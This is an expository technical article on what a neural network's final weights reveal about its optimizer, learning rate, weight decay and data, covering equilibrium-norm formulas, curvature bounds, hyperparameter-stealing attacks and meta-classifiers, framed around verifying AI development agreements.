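# What the final weights of a neural network reveal about how it was trained

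## Weights, training settings and what counts as a trace

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train the network, a program repeatedly feeds it examples, measures its errors and changes the weights slightly. A developer who releases a model often releases little besides the file of final weights. That file does not record the rule that changed the weights, the speed of the changes or the data behind them. Some of those choices still leave a trace, which is a measurable property of the finished model that depends on how its developer trained it. Researchers who study traces try to establish which parts of a training history an outsider can infer from the finished model, how reliably, and whether the inference would still work if the developer tried to prevent it.

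### One training step

Most weights are stored in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function to the next layer. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on some examples. The gradient lists, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A training step computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and uses it to move the weights in a direction that should lower the loss.

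The rule that turns gradients into weight updates is the optimizer. The simplest is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, write with weight decay as

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_t - \alpha \nabla f_t(\theta_t).$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights at step $t$, $\nabla f_t$ is the gradient on that step's batch, $\alpha$ is the learning rate (the step size) and $\lambda$ is the weight decay, the small fraction of every weight subtracted at each step. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.001$, a weight of 2 whose gradient is 3 becomes $0.999 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.698$. The learning rate, weight decay, batch size and optimizer are training settings, or hyperparameters, which people choose and the network does not learn.

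AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter built from the older optimizer Adam, gives each weight its own step size. It keeps a running average $m$ of that weight's recent gradients and another, $v$, of their squares. In the form most software now uses, the update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\left(\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} + \lambda\,\theta_t\right),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$, the hats mark a correction for the averages having started at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The division takes out most of the gradient's size. On the very first step the fraction is almost exactly $+1$ or $-1$ for every weight with a nonzero gradient, whether the slope was steep or shallow.

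### Singular values, stable rank and Muon

The third optimizer, Muon, treats a matrix as a whole, so it needs one more idea. Multiplying by a matrix stretches some directions more than others, and the singular values are the stretching factors along its principal directions. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$A$ stretches the diagonal direction $(1,1)$ by a factor of 3 and does not change the length of $(1,-1)$, so its singular values are 3 and 1. $B$ stretches every direction by $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$, so both of its singular values are 2.24. The full list of a matrix's singular values is called its spectrum.

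Stable rank summarizes the spectrum in one number, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared one. For $A$ that is $(9+1)/9 \approx 1.11$; for $B$ it is $(5+5)/5 = 2$. $A$ stretches its input mainly along one direction, while $B$ stretches it equally along two. The sizes of the individual weights don't reveal this difference, because the entries of the two matrices differ only in one sign.

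Muon dates from 2024. *NorMuon* (2025), which proposes a variant, sets out the original in three lines:

$$M_t = \mu M_{t-1} + \nabla L(W_{t-1}), \qquad O_t = \mathrm{NS5}(M_t), \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta_t O_t.$$

$M_t$ is the momentum, a running sum of gradients in which the older ones are multiplied by $\mu$ at each step. NS5 is five rounds of the Newton-Schulz iteration, a matrix polynomial that pushes all the singular values of the momentum towards 1. In the notation of *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), it turns $U\Sigma V^\top$ into approximately $UV^\top$, which keeps the directions $U$ and $V$ but removes the singular values $\Sigma$.

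Suppose the first gradient in a training run is the matrix $A$. Leaving out weight decay, the learning rate and the minus sign, the three optimizers make these first moves:

| Optimizer | First update | Singular values | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | $\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$ | 3 and 1 | 1.11 |
| AdamW | $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ | 2 and 0 | 1 |
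| Muon | $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ | 1 and 1 | 2 |

This is the basic reason to expect an optimizer to leave a trace in the spectrum, but the example covers only one step of a toy problem. The difference between the updates depends on the data as well as the update rule, since all three would have had a stable rank of 2 if the first gradient had been $B$. Final weights are the sum of random starting values and a great many updates, so only experiments can show how much of the difference remains.

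AdamW and Muon are the optimizers that matter most for current language models. Do, Dereich and Jentzen (2026), in *On MUON optimization*, report that the top-ranked language models whose developers disclose an optimizer all use AdamW, Muon or a variant of Muon, with the Muon family well ahead. A single model can use different optimizers for different weights, though. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek used Muon for most weights and AdamW for the embeddings (the table that turns words into vectors), the prediction head and the normalization layers. A few months later, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company switched the embeddings and the head to a third rule, a "Sinkhorn-balanced" update. An analyst therefore has to infer the optimizer for each part of such a model separately.

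### Schedules, stages and log-likelihood

Developers rarely hold the learning rate fixed. *Curvature-Conditioned Multiscale Momentum with Sphere Constraints for LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses two common schedules. In the cosine schedule, the rate rises in a straight line to its peak (the warmup), then falls along a cosine curve to 5% of the peak. The warmup-stable-decay schedule holds the peak rate for most of training and lowers it over the last 30% of steps. Real runs mix these shapes. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one, or a comparable unit of image data). It lowered the rate along a cosine curve between 28 and 40 trillion tokens and then held it at the bottom, so training took its smallest steps on the last ninth of the data.

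The schedule also governs how fast old contributions fade. In the usual convention, as in the AdamW formula above, the program multiplies the weight decay by the learning rate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a weight decay of 0.1 on its Muon weights and a peak learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$, so on that convention each step at the peak removed one part in 50,000 of every weight. With no new gradients, a weight would lose half its size in about 35,000 steps. At the final rate, ten times lower, that would take about 350,000. (Loshchilov and Hutter's original algorithm multiplied the decay by the schedule but not by the base learning rate, so the same value of $\lambda$ in two training reports need not mean the same shrinkage.)

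Language models are usually trained in at least two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a huge, general body of text. In fine-tuning, the developer or someone else who has the weights continues training on a smaller, more selective set, such as example conversations. Different organizations can therefore train the same model at different stages, with different settings. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) reports results for all four combinations of AdamW and Muon across the two stages, in models with 1.2 billion weights. Among the models with the longest pretraining, those pretrained with Muon averaged 33.8% on a test of school mathematics when fine-tuned with Muon and 30.8% when fine-tuned with AdamW. Those pretrained with AdamW averaged 27.8% when fine-tuned with AdamW and 26.4% when fine-tuned with Muon.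 Gaps that small would hardly stop anyone from switching optimizers, so any fine-tuned model could realistically have been trained with more than one.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The log-likelihood of a text is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the text's actual tokens. If a three-token text gets probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its log-likelihood is $\ln(1/64) \approx -4.16$. Higher probabilities would bring it closer to zero. Pretraining raises the average log-likelihood of the training text, so log-likelihood is a natural place to look for traces of data, as the spectrum is for traces of the optimizer.

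### Three levels of access

An investigator with only the access of an ordinary customer of a commercial service can send inputs and read the outputs, which sometimes include probabilities. An investigator who has the weights can also compute every spectrum, the log-likelihood of any text and the gradient on any example, and can train the model further to see how it responds.

An investigator with the fullest access has the training transcript as well as the weights. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the transcript as a record of checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and everything needed to repeat the run: the data, the settings, and the random seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices. The investigator can re-run short stretches of training and compare the result with the next checkpoint.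 This puts them in a much stronger position than having the weights alone, because they can check one stated history instead of searching among many.

Even so, weights alone are a poor starting point for a re-run. As Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) point out in their survey *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, the next update also depends on the optimizer's running averages and on the program that picks the next batch. A gradient's contribution to such an average halves every $\log 0.5 / \log \beta$ steps, where $\beta$ is the fraction of the average kept at each step. This is about 14 steps for a momentum of 0.95, as in the DeepSeek models, and about 690 for the average of squared gradients at the 0.999 in Loshchilov and Hutter's algorithm. Developers usually leave these averages out of a public release, and they can't be recovered from the final weights alone, though their effects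 on earlier updates remain in the weights.

### Why a trace seldom picks out one history

*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that a neural network's loss has many low points and that different optimizers end in different ones. This is why the final weights can carry traces of the optimizer. If the loss had a single lowest point and every optimizer reached it, the final weights would carry no information about which one had been used. In one of the paper's examples, a small network was trained on three scrambled versions of a set of handwritten digits, one after another. This was done from identical starting weights with SGD, AdamW and Shampoo, an optimizer that takes account of how weights interact. The Shampoo network ended with internal representations that occupied fewer dimensions than those of the other two.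 The evidence is modest, because the paper offers its examples as something close to thought experiments. The settings were also tuned separately for each optimizer, so the experiment compares combinations of optimizer and settings rather than optimizers alone.

Even on a bowl-shaped loss, training may not settle at the minimum. Do and colleagues prove this for Muon on a very simple problem, finding the average of a set of random numbers by minimizing the squared distance to them. If the numbers are skewed to one side, Muon fails to converge to the average for almost every batch size. Intuitively, with a single weight, Muon's normalization keeps little more than the sign of the momentum, so it balances upward and downward pushes by how often they occur rather than by how big they are. This leads somewhere nearer a median than a mean. Their bound on the remaining error shrinks as the batches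 grow. The end point can therefore depend on both the optimizer and the batch size, but an investigator would have to know the true average, and hence something about the data, to notice the offset.

Different training histories can also end in exactly the same weights. Loshchilov and Hutter show that, under SGD, weight decay $\lambda$ takes the same steps as no weight decay plus a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda'}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ on the loss, provided that $\lambda' = \lambda/\alpha$. No measurement of the weights could therefore tell the two methods apart. Under Adam the equivalence fails, because dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ also weakens the penalty's pull on weights with large gradients, so the choice of method could in principle leave a trace. Multiplying the whole loss by ten, however, doesn't change Adam's updates apart from the effect of $\epsilon$, so it would leave little or no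 trace.

Counting bits shows more generally that vast numbers of conceivable datasets must share the same final weights, whatever the optimizer. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights holds 16 trillion bits, but specifying a training set of 45 trillion tokens would take 45 trillion bits even if each token could have only two values. This rules out reading the full training history back from the weights, but still allows strong conclusions about plausible datasets, because most of the conceivable ones would be gibberish. Different weights can also compute the same function, as when two neurons in a hidden layer are swapped along with all their connections.

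A trace therefore narrows down the ways a network could have been trained. For example, a spectrum might make AdamW with heavy weight decay likely and Muon unlikely, but still fit thousands of combinations of data, seed and schedule.

### What to ask of a trace

A trace is stronger evidence if it is large, rarely misleads, has few other possible causes and is hard to remove. Its size matters relative to the spread between runs that differ only in their random seed, because a difference that is clear in the average of a hundred networks may be too small to show how any one of them was trained. False positives also matter, especially when few models broke the rule being tested. Suppose 10 models in 1,000 broke it, and a test catches all 10 but also flags 1% of the rest. About half of the roughly 20 models it flags will not have broken the rule. Other causes can be hard to rule out. A low stable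 rank might come from the optimizer, but a different weight decay, a longer run or a later fine-tune might produce one too. Traces also differ in how easily they can be removed. The neuron swap above is easy, doesn't affect performance and would defeat any test that relies on the order of neurons. Removing other traces may require heavy retraining or cause a loss of performance that the model's owner would notice.

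How much the last question matters depends on whether the developer is honest. An honest developer may have bad records. For example, a configuration file may state one weight decay while a bug applied another, or nobody may have written down a fine-tune. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis find that reports often leave out whether momentum was reset between stages, or the exact order of the data. Even a fragile trace can settle such a case, because nobody is working against the investigator. An evader has the weights and wants to hide or falsify how they were trained. The evader can remove traces, may also plant false ones, and can choose a strange and inefficient recipe because no test is designed to detect it. Scher and Thiergart warn against assuming that a government could only do what AI companies now do to save money. A pattern found in every ordinary AdamW run might be missing from a run designed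 to avoid it.

Verifiers of AI agreements and rules care about traces because they may have to check claims about training they did not watch. Scher and Thiergart consider how governments could verify each other's compliance with an agreement on AI development, such as a ban on training runs above some amount of computation. They assume that the monitored state takes part but may lie, and that it might spend billions of dollars to evade the checks. Re-running parts of a declared training run could confirm nearly everything about it, including the data and settings, but would require a data center that both sides trust with some of their most sensitive secrets. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this method is one to five years away. A test on finished weights would need only one copy of the model, without access to the chips or code. It could contradict a false declaration or show an inspector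 which part of a transcript to re-run first. But a trace that is easy to remove would give almost no assurance against a state with that much to spend.

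## Equations that link final weights to learning rate and weight decay

For most training settings, the only way to find out what trace they leave is to train networks and examine them. For the learning rate and weight decay, however, theory supplies a few equations that relate one or both settings to a quantity that can be computed from the finished model. In principle, an investigator can compute that quantity and solve for the setting. But each equation makes assumptions about the training run, and the runs that produce large language models typically don't meet all of them.

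### Solving for the penalty at a minimum

The cleanest case is a model that has reached the exact minimum of a known objective. Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, study algorithms that choose the weights $w$ to minimize $L(w) + \lambda R(w)$. Here $L$ is the loss on the training data, $R$ is a penalty on large weights (often the sum of their squares), and $\lambda$ fixes how heavily the penalty counts. Under plain gradient descent, such a squared penalty does the same job as weight decay. At a minimum the gradient of the whole objective is zero:

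$$\nabla L(w) + \lambda \nabla R(w) = 0.$$

Anyone who has the weights and the training data can compute both gradients, which leaves $\lambda$ as the only unknown.

A model with one weight predicts $y = wx$ and is trained on two points, $(1,2)$ and $(2,3)$. With squared errors and the penalty $\lambda w^2$, the objective is $(2-w)^2 + (3-2w)^2 + \lambda w^2$, and for $\lambda = 3$ it is smallest at $w = 1$. An investigator who knows the two points, the form of the objective and the final weight can recover $\lambda$. At $w = 1$, the gradient of the loss is $-2(2-1) - 4(3-2) = -6$ and the gradient of the penalty is $2\lambda w = 2\lambda$. These sum to zero only if $\lambda = 3$.

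Each weight in a real model gives one such equation, and all the equations share the same $\lambda$. No single value satisfies every equation exactly, so Wang and Gong use the least-squares estimate, $\hat\lambda = -a^\top b / a^\top a$, where $b$ lists the loss gradients and $a$ the penalty gradients. The same method handles objectives with two penalties and two unknowns. Comparing the values of $\lambda$ implied by different weights is also a useful check. If they differ widely, the investigator has the wrong data or the wrong loss, or the model never reached a minimum.

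Wang and Gong tested this on six public datasets of 100 to 45,210 examples, with true values of $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 1,000. The models were linear and kernel methods and small neural networks with three layers. For the regression methods, the estimates were off by less than one part in 10,000. Ridge regression, the method in the example above, gave the best results because a formula yields its exact minimum, while most other methods stop slightly short of theirs. The attacker doesn't always need to be given the weights. Amazon's machine-learning service hid them, so Wang and Gong trained a logistic regression model on 3% of the training data, worked out its weights from 200 queries, and estimated its $\lambda$ from those. They then reused that $\lambda$ to train a second model on all the data. This cut the cost from \$1.02 to \$0.16, and the accuracy was within 1% of the more expensive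 model's.

Wang and Gong prove that the error in $\hat\lambda$ grows in proportion to the distance from the minimum when that distance is small. In the two-point example, $\hat\lambda = 8/w - 5$, so if training had stopped at $w = 0.9$, which is 10% too small, the estimate would have been 3.89, which is about 30% too large.

This suggests rounding the weights before release as a defense. Rounding to one decimal place reduced every method's performance by less than 2%. On a diabetes dataset, it multiplied the error in estimating $\lambda$ by about $10^{11}$ for ridge regression (from almost nothing), but only by about 100 for LASSO, which penalizes the absolute values of the weights. LASSO's $\lambda$ could still be estimated to roughly one part in a thousand on all the regression datasets. The methods differ because the estimate divides by the penalty's gradient. For a squared penalty, that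 gradient is proportional to the weights, which are often small, so slight errors in them cause large errors in the estimate. For LASSO, the gradient is plus or minus 1 for every nonzero weight, regardless of its size.

None of this is easy to apply to a large language model. Outsiders rarely have the full training set, and they also need to know the training algorithm. Wang and Gong concede that their attack fails without it, since two algorithms with different values of $\lambda$ could produce identical weights. Developers usually stop a large run when the planned data or budget runs out, and the gradient may not be close to zero by then. AdamW divides the gradient by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ but not the decay term, so even a converged run would satisfy $\hat m/\sqrt{\hat v} = -\lambda w$ on average, and the investigator would have to estimate $\hat v$ from fresh batches. The equation also doesn't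 contain the learning rate, because the location of a minimum doesn't depend on it.

### The size at which weights settle

A second kind of balance requires neither the data nor a minimum of the loss. *Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2024) describes how the length, or norm, of a weight vector changes during training. Gradient updates tend to be roughly at right angles to the weights, so by Pythagoras they make the vector longer. Weight decay makes it shorter, and it removes more from a long vector than from a short one. At some length the two effects cancel, and the norm then holds steady while the direction keeps changing, which can happen while the loss is still falling.

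For AdamW the derivation is short. Let $w$ contain $C$ weights, and let $u$ be the contribution of one gradient, so that each step turns $w$ into $(1-\eta\lambda)w + u$. Kosson and colleagues assume that noise from the random choice of batches dominates the gradient, which makes training a random walk. The contribution $u$ then has no preferred direction relative to $w$, and the cross term between them averages to zero. Because AdamW divides by $\sqrt{\hat v}$, each coordinate of the normalized gradient has a mean square of about 1, so the mean of $\lVert u\rVert^2$ is $\eta^2 C$. Therefore

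$$\mathbb{E}\lVert w_{t+1}\rVert^2 = (1-\eta\lambda)^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert w_t\rVert^2 + \eta^2 C.$$

Setting the two norms equal gives

$$\lVert w\rVert^2 = \frac{\eta C}{2\lambda - \eta\lambda^2} \approx \frac{\eta C}{2\lambda},$$

so the typical size of a single weight is $\sqrt{\eta/(2\lambda)}$. Momentum drops out of the result. AdamW spreads each gradient over many later steps, but the shares add up to one, and $u$ stands for their total.

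With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, the typical weight settles at $\sqrt{0.0015} \approx 0.039$. By the recurrence, each step closes a fraction $2\eta\lambda$ of the gap between the current squared norm and its final value, so the gap shrinks to about 37% of its initial size after $1/(2\eta\lambda) \approx 17{,}000$ steps and to 5% after 50,000. If the weights start at a typical size of 0.02, they reach 0.033 after 17,000 steps and 0.038 after 50,000. After a much shorter run, the final weights mostly reflect how the developer initialized them. Kosson and colleagues found this in one of their baselines, a small translation model whose weight decay was too low for it to reach equilibrium during the run.

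*Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from partly the same group, gives the settled norm without the factor of 2. The derivation above and the simulated random walks in the 2024 paper both support including the 2. The later paper's argument depends only on the proportionality, but an investigator who left out the 2 would halve the estimate of $\eta/\lambda$.

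The constant also depends on the optimizer, and for some optimizers so does the whole form of the equation:

| Optimizer | Settled norm, from Kosson and colleagues | What else the investigator must know |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | $\sqrt{\dfrac{\eta C}{2\lambda}}$ | Nothing |
| Lion | $\sqrt{\dfrac{\eta C}{\pi\lambda\kappa}}$, with $\kappa = (1-\beta_1)^2 + \beta_1^2\,\dfrac{1-\beta_2}{1+\beta_2}$ | Both momentum constants |
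| SGD with momentum $\alpha$ | $\sqrt[4]{\dfrac{\eta\, G^2}{2\lambda(1-\alpha)}}$ | $G^2$, the mean squared length of the gradient when the weights have length 1 |

An investigator has to identify the optimizer before estimating $\eta/\lambda$ from the size of the weights. Lion moves every weight by the same amount and takes only the direction from its momentum. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$, its weights settle about 6.7 times larger than AdamW's at the same learning rate and weight decay, so an investigator who mistook a Lion run for an AdamW run would overestimate $\eta/\lambda$ by a factor of about 45. Under SGD, the norm depends on the size of the gradients, so the estimate again requires data. The size of Muon's updates, like Lion's, doesn't depend on the size of the gradients, so its weights should reach a similar balance, but the constant would have to account for its momentum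 and any rescaling of the updates.

### How far real networks follow the formula

Real training differs from a random walk, and the assumption that matters most is that gradients are perpendicular to the weights. This holds exactly for weights that feed straight into a normalization layer. Such a layer rescales its input to a standard size, so doubling the weights doesn't change the output, and the gradient has no component along them. Someone who wants to hide how the network was trained can also rescale these weights without changing the output. For other weights, the gradient can have a component along the weights, which Kosson and colleagues show acts as extra weight decay, positive or negative. The norm then reveals the ratio of the learning rate to the effective decay, which includes this extra term, rather than to the decay set in the configuration file.

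Kosson and colleagues checked how large this problem was in several small networks. In an image classifier with normalization, the predicted norms closely matched the measured ones after the initial phase, and they still matched well in a version without normalization. In a 124-million-weight GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia text, the gradients consistently pushed the weights slightly outwards, which weakened the decay, but they still judged the predictions reasonable. The predictions were worse for VGG-13, an older image network. Without normalization, the gradients pushed some of its weights strongly outwards, and this push grew late in training, probably because a classifier that already gets its training examples right can keep lowering its loss by making its outputs larger. The corrected formula fitted those weights during the middle of training, but computing the correction requires gradients,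 which in turn require data.

In *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained language models based on LLaMA, the design of Meta's open models. The models had width 512 (the length of the vector that represents each token) and were trained with AdamW at a constant learning rate after a short warmup. Doubling the weight decay shrank all the singular values by a factor of about $\sqrt2$, as the formula predicts, and hardly changed the shape of the spectrum. Stable rank depends only on that shape, so it would not have revealed the change. They also trained a two-layer network on random inputs and random error signals. The typical size of its weights again settled in proportion to $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$, so the trace doesn't seem to depend on the model having learned anything.

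The typical weight is safer to measure than the largest singular value because its formula doesn't depend on width. Fan and colleagues found that, for a fixed $\eta/\lambda$, the largest singular value grows roughly as the width to the power 0.75, but this exponent is an empirical fit for one family of models. In a matrix of independent random numbers, the largest singular value would grow as the square root of the width.

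### One norm, two unknowns

The norm of one checkpoint can give the ratio $\eta/\lambda$ but not $\eta$ or $\lambda$ separately. A learning rate of 0.0003 with a weight decay of 0.1 leaves weights of the same size as 0.003 with 1, or 0.00003 with 0.01. When Fan and colleagues multiplied both settings by the same factor, the singular values barely changed.

Even the ratio assumes that the run used weight decay. Kosson and colleagues explain in the 2025 paper that without weight decay the weights keep growing, and that once their accumulated updates exceed their initial values, their norm is proportional to the peak learning rate. In the random-walk model, the typical weight after $T$ steps at a constant learning rate $\eta$ is $\eta\sqrt{T}$. At a learning rate of 0.0003, this is 0.039 after 17,000 steps, about the same as after a long run at that learning rate with a weight decay of 0.1.

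The ratio of learning rate to weight decay is still useful to know, because a model's performance wouldn't reveal it. When Fan and colleagues trained models on 5 billion tokens with many combinations of settings, they found a wide range of combinations that gave nearly equal losses, with higher weight decay paired with a lower learning rate. Two models at opposite ends of this range perform almost equally well but have weights of quite different sizes.

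A second checkpoint can separate the two settings. In equilibrium, according to Kosson and colleagues, AdamW turns each weight vector by an average angle of

$$\sqrt{2\eta\lambda\,\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}}$$

per step (in radians), which depends on the product of the settings. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the first pair above gives 0.1 degrees per step and the second gives 1 degree. Released checkpoints are usually much further apart than one step, but in the random-walk model the cosine of the angle between two of them, $k$ steps apart, is about $e^{-\eta\lambda k}$. For $k = 1{,}000$ this is 0.97 for the first pair and 0.05 for the second. The product and the ratio together then give both $\eta$ and $\lambda$. Real networks probably turn less over long stretches than this suggests, since some of what they learn early remains useful, so the estimate of the product would tend to come out low.

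### What a falling learning rate leaves behind

The equations so far assume a constant learning rate, but in practice it usually changes during training. As the learning rate falls, the norm at which the weights would settle (their equilibrium norm) falls too, but the weights shrink more and more slowly because AdamW multiplies the weight decay by the learning rate. Kosson and colleagues observed this in an image classifier trained with a cosine schedule, where the weights shrank too slowly late in training and ended above their equilibrium norm.

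Applying the recurrence step by step shows what remains at the end. If $s$ is the typical size of a weight after $T$ steps and the initial values have faded, then

$$s^2 \approx \sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t^2\, e^{-2\lambda(\eta_{t+1} + \dots + \eta_T)}.$$

Each step adds its squared learning rate, and later steps shrink that contribution by an amount that depends on the sum of their learning rates. When the later rates sum to $1/(2\lambda)$, which is 5 for a weight decay of 0.1, the contribution has fallen to 37%. The final size is therefore a smoothed average of past learning rates. Steps at the very end of a learning rate decay are too small to add or erase much, so they leave the size nearly unchanged.

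Suppose a run settles at a learning rate of 0.0003 with a weight decay of 0.1, and the developer then lowers the rate linearly to zero over 20,000 steps. The equilibrium size for the last step is zero, but the formula gives a final size of 0.035. An investigator who assumed a constant rate would infer a ratio of learning rate to weight decay of 0.0025, which is 83% of the true ratio at the peak. With the same settings but a decline over 200,000 steps, the final size is 0.023 and the inferred ratio is only 36% of the peak value. An investigator who knows the shape of the schedule can correct for this, but one who has only the final size can't tell a high peak followed by a long decline from a lower peak followed by a short one.

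This is less of a problem when checking a developer's declaration than when reconstructing an unknown run. The declared optimizer, schedule and weight decay imply a weight norm, which the sum above roughly predicts.

### Products of matrices and low rank

Weight decay can change the shape of a spectrum as well as its scale. Suppose a network multiplies by two matrices $P$ and $Q$ with nothing between them, so that only the product $W = PQ$ affects the output, and training penalizes the squared entries of both. Many pairs give the same $W$, and the penalty favors the pair with the smallest sum of squared entries. If the factors are single numbers with $pq = c$, the smallest value of $\tfrac12(p^2+q^2)$ is $|c|$, so penalizing the squares of the factors amounts to penalizing the absolute value of the product. For matrices, the smallest value of $\tfrac12(\lVert P\rVert^2 + \lVert Q\rVert^2)$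 is the sum of the singular values of $W$, called its nuclear norm. The factors $P = U\Sigma^{1/2}$ and $Q = \Sigma^{1/2}V^\top$ reach this minimum, where $W = U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition.

This favors low rank, because an absolute-value penalty pushes equally hard on small and large singular values. For example, the matrix $A$ from the comparison of optimizers has singular values 3 and 1 and a stable rank of 1.11. If the loss is half the squared distance between $W$ and $A$ and the decay strength is 1, decay on the factors subtracts 1 from each singular value, leaving 2 and 0. The stable rank falls to 1 and one direction disappears. The same decay applied directly to $W$ would halve the original values to 1.5 and 0.5 and leave the stable rank at 1.11.

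Matrix pairs like this occur in attention layers, which let each token draw information from others in a transformer, the design behind most current language models. *Weight Decay Induces Low-Rank Attention Layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) makes the prediction for these layers. The argument also implies that the two factors must satisfy $P^\top P = QQ^\top$ at a minimum of the penalized loss, which an investigator could test without any data by computing both sides and comparing them. A good match would suggest that the developer used weight decay and trained long enough for it to act, though it wouldn't show how strong the decay was.

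The argument depends on the assumptions that nothing comes between the two matrices, that the decay acts as a penalty on the loss, and that training ends near a minimum with little noise. Real models violate all three to some degree. Many apply a rotation or a normalization between the query and key matrices, one of the pairs in question, and AdamW's decay isn't equivalent to a penalty. The norm formula also relies on the opposite assumption about noise, that random updates keep restoring every direction that decay shrinks. Fan and colleagues found that doubling the weight decay left the shape of the spectra nearly unchanged, which looks more like the noisy case. But they plotted spectra for feed-forward layers, which have a nonlinear function between their matrices, so this doesn't refute the claim about attention.

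### Curvature and the learning rate

Another relation involves only the learning rate $\eta$. Near a minimum, the loss along a given direction is approximately $\tfrac12 h w^2$, where $w$ is the displacement from the minimum and $h$ is the curvature, meaning how quickly the slope changes. A step of gradient descent turns $w$ into $(1-\eta h)w$, which is smaller in magnitude only if $h < 2/\eta$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. At a curvature of 19, each step multiplies $w$ by $-0.9$, so the weight jumps from side to side and slowly approaches the minimum. At 21, the factor is $-1.1$ and the weight moves away. A network that has converged under full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole dataset at every step, therefore can't have a curvature above $2/\eta$ in any direction.

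By itself this gives only an upper bound on the learning rate. It becomes an estimate if training tends to end close to the limit, and *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) reported that it often does. The "edge" is a curvature of $2/\eta$. An investigator would measure the greatest curvature $h$ of the loss on the training data, which is feasible without computing the full table of second derivatives, and estimate $\eta$ as $2/h$.

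Small batches lower the limit on curvature. If the curvature varies from batch to batch with mean $h$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared distance to the minimum shrinks only when $h + \sigma^2/h < 2/\eta$. When half the batches have no curvature and the rest have $2h$, the limit on $h$ is halved, from 20 to 10 in the example. The greatest curvature then depends on the batch size and the data as well as the learning rate, so setting it equal to $2/\eta$ would overestimate the learning rate.

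Adaptive optimizers and momentum move the limit again. For Adam with its running averages held fixed, the same calculation gives

$$\frac{2(1+\beta_1)}{(1-\beta_1)\,\eta},$$

which is $38/\eta$ for $\beta_1 = 0.9$. This limit applies to the curvature after dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v}$, and most releases leave $\hat v$ out. A decaying schedule causes trouble here as well. As the learning rate approaches zero the limit rises without bound, and the curvature has no need to follow it.

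Even if the curvature revealed the learning rate of a large AdamW run, using that rate with the norm to find the weight decay would require conflicting assumptions, because the simple $2/\eta$ rule assumes that the gradient has no noise and the norm formula assumes that noise dominates it. The $2/\eta$ rule combines better with Wang and Gong's method, which also needs the training data and a model whose weights have stopped changing. For a small network trained to a minimum by full-batch gradient descent, an investigator could find the weight decay with their method and estimate the learning rate from the curvature.

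## Classifiers that read training settings from thousands of small networks

Theory gives equations for only a few settings, but researchers can look for traces of a setting without having a theory of training or knowing in advance what the traces look like. They train thousands of networks with randomly chosen settings, then train a second model, called a meta-classifier, to predict one of those settings from the finished weights. If the meta-classifier does better than guessing on networks it wasn't trained on, the setting left a trace.

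Choosing each setting independently at random prevents a classifier from inferring one setting from another. If all the Adam networks in a collection had learned from the same images, for example, a classifier could identify the optimizer by recognizing the images. Independent choices also make the task harder than comparing two networks that differ in one setting, because the classifier has to detect that setting's effect among networks that differ in everything else too, including their random seeds.

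### Sixteen thousand image networks

Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, carried out the founding study. They trained 16,000 small convolutional networks, which recognize images by sliding small grids of weights, called filters, across them. They kept 20 snapshots of each network from different points in training, or 320,000 in all. In 13,000 of the networks the architecture varied as well as the training, and the number of weights ranged from about 20,000 to 390,000. The other 3,000 shared one architecture with 92,868 weights. On this fixed-architecture set, they tried to predict six settings:

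| Setting | Options | Accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN, STL-10 | 20% |
| Batch size | 32, 64, 128, 256 | 25% |
| Augmentation (random distortion of the training images) | Off, on | 50% |
| Optimizer | Adam, RMSProp, SGD with momentum | 33% |
| Activation (the nonlinear function between layers) | ReLU, ELU, sigmoid, tanh | 25% |
| Initialization (the rule for starting values) | Constant, normal, Glorot uniform, Glorot normal | 25% |

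Some combinations of settings produced networks that learned almost nothing, so Eilertsen and colleagues discarded every network below a minimum test accuracy. That left 1,758 fixed-architecture networks for training the classifiers and 880 for testing them.

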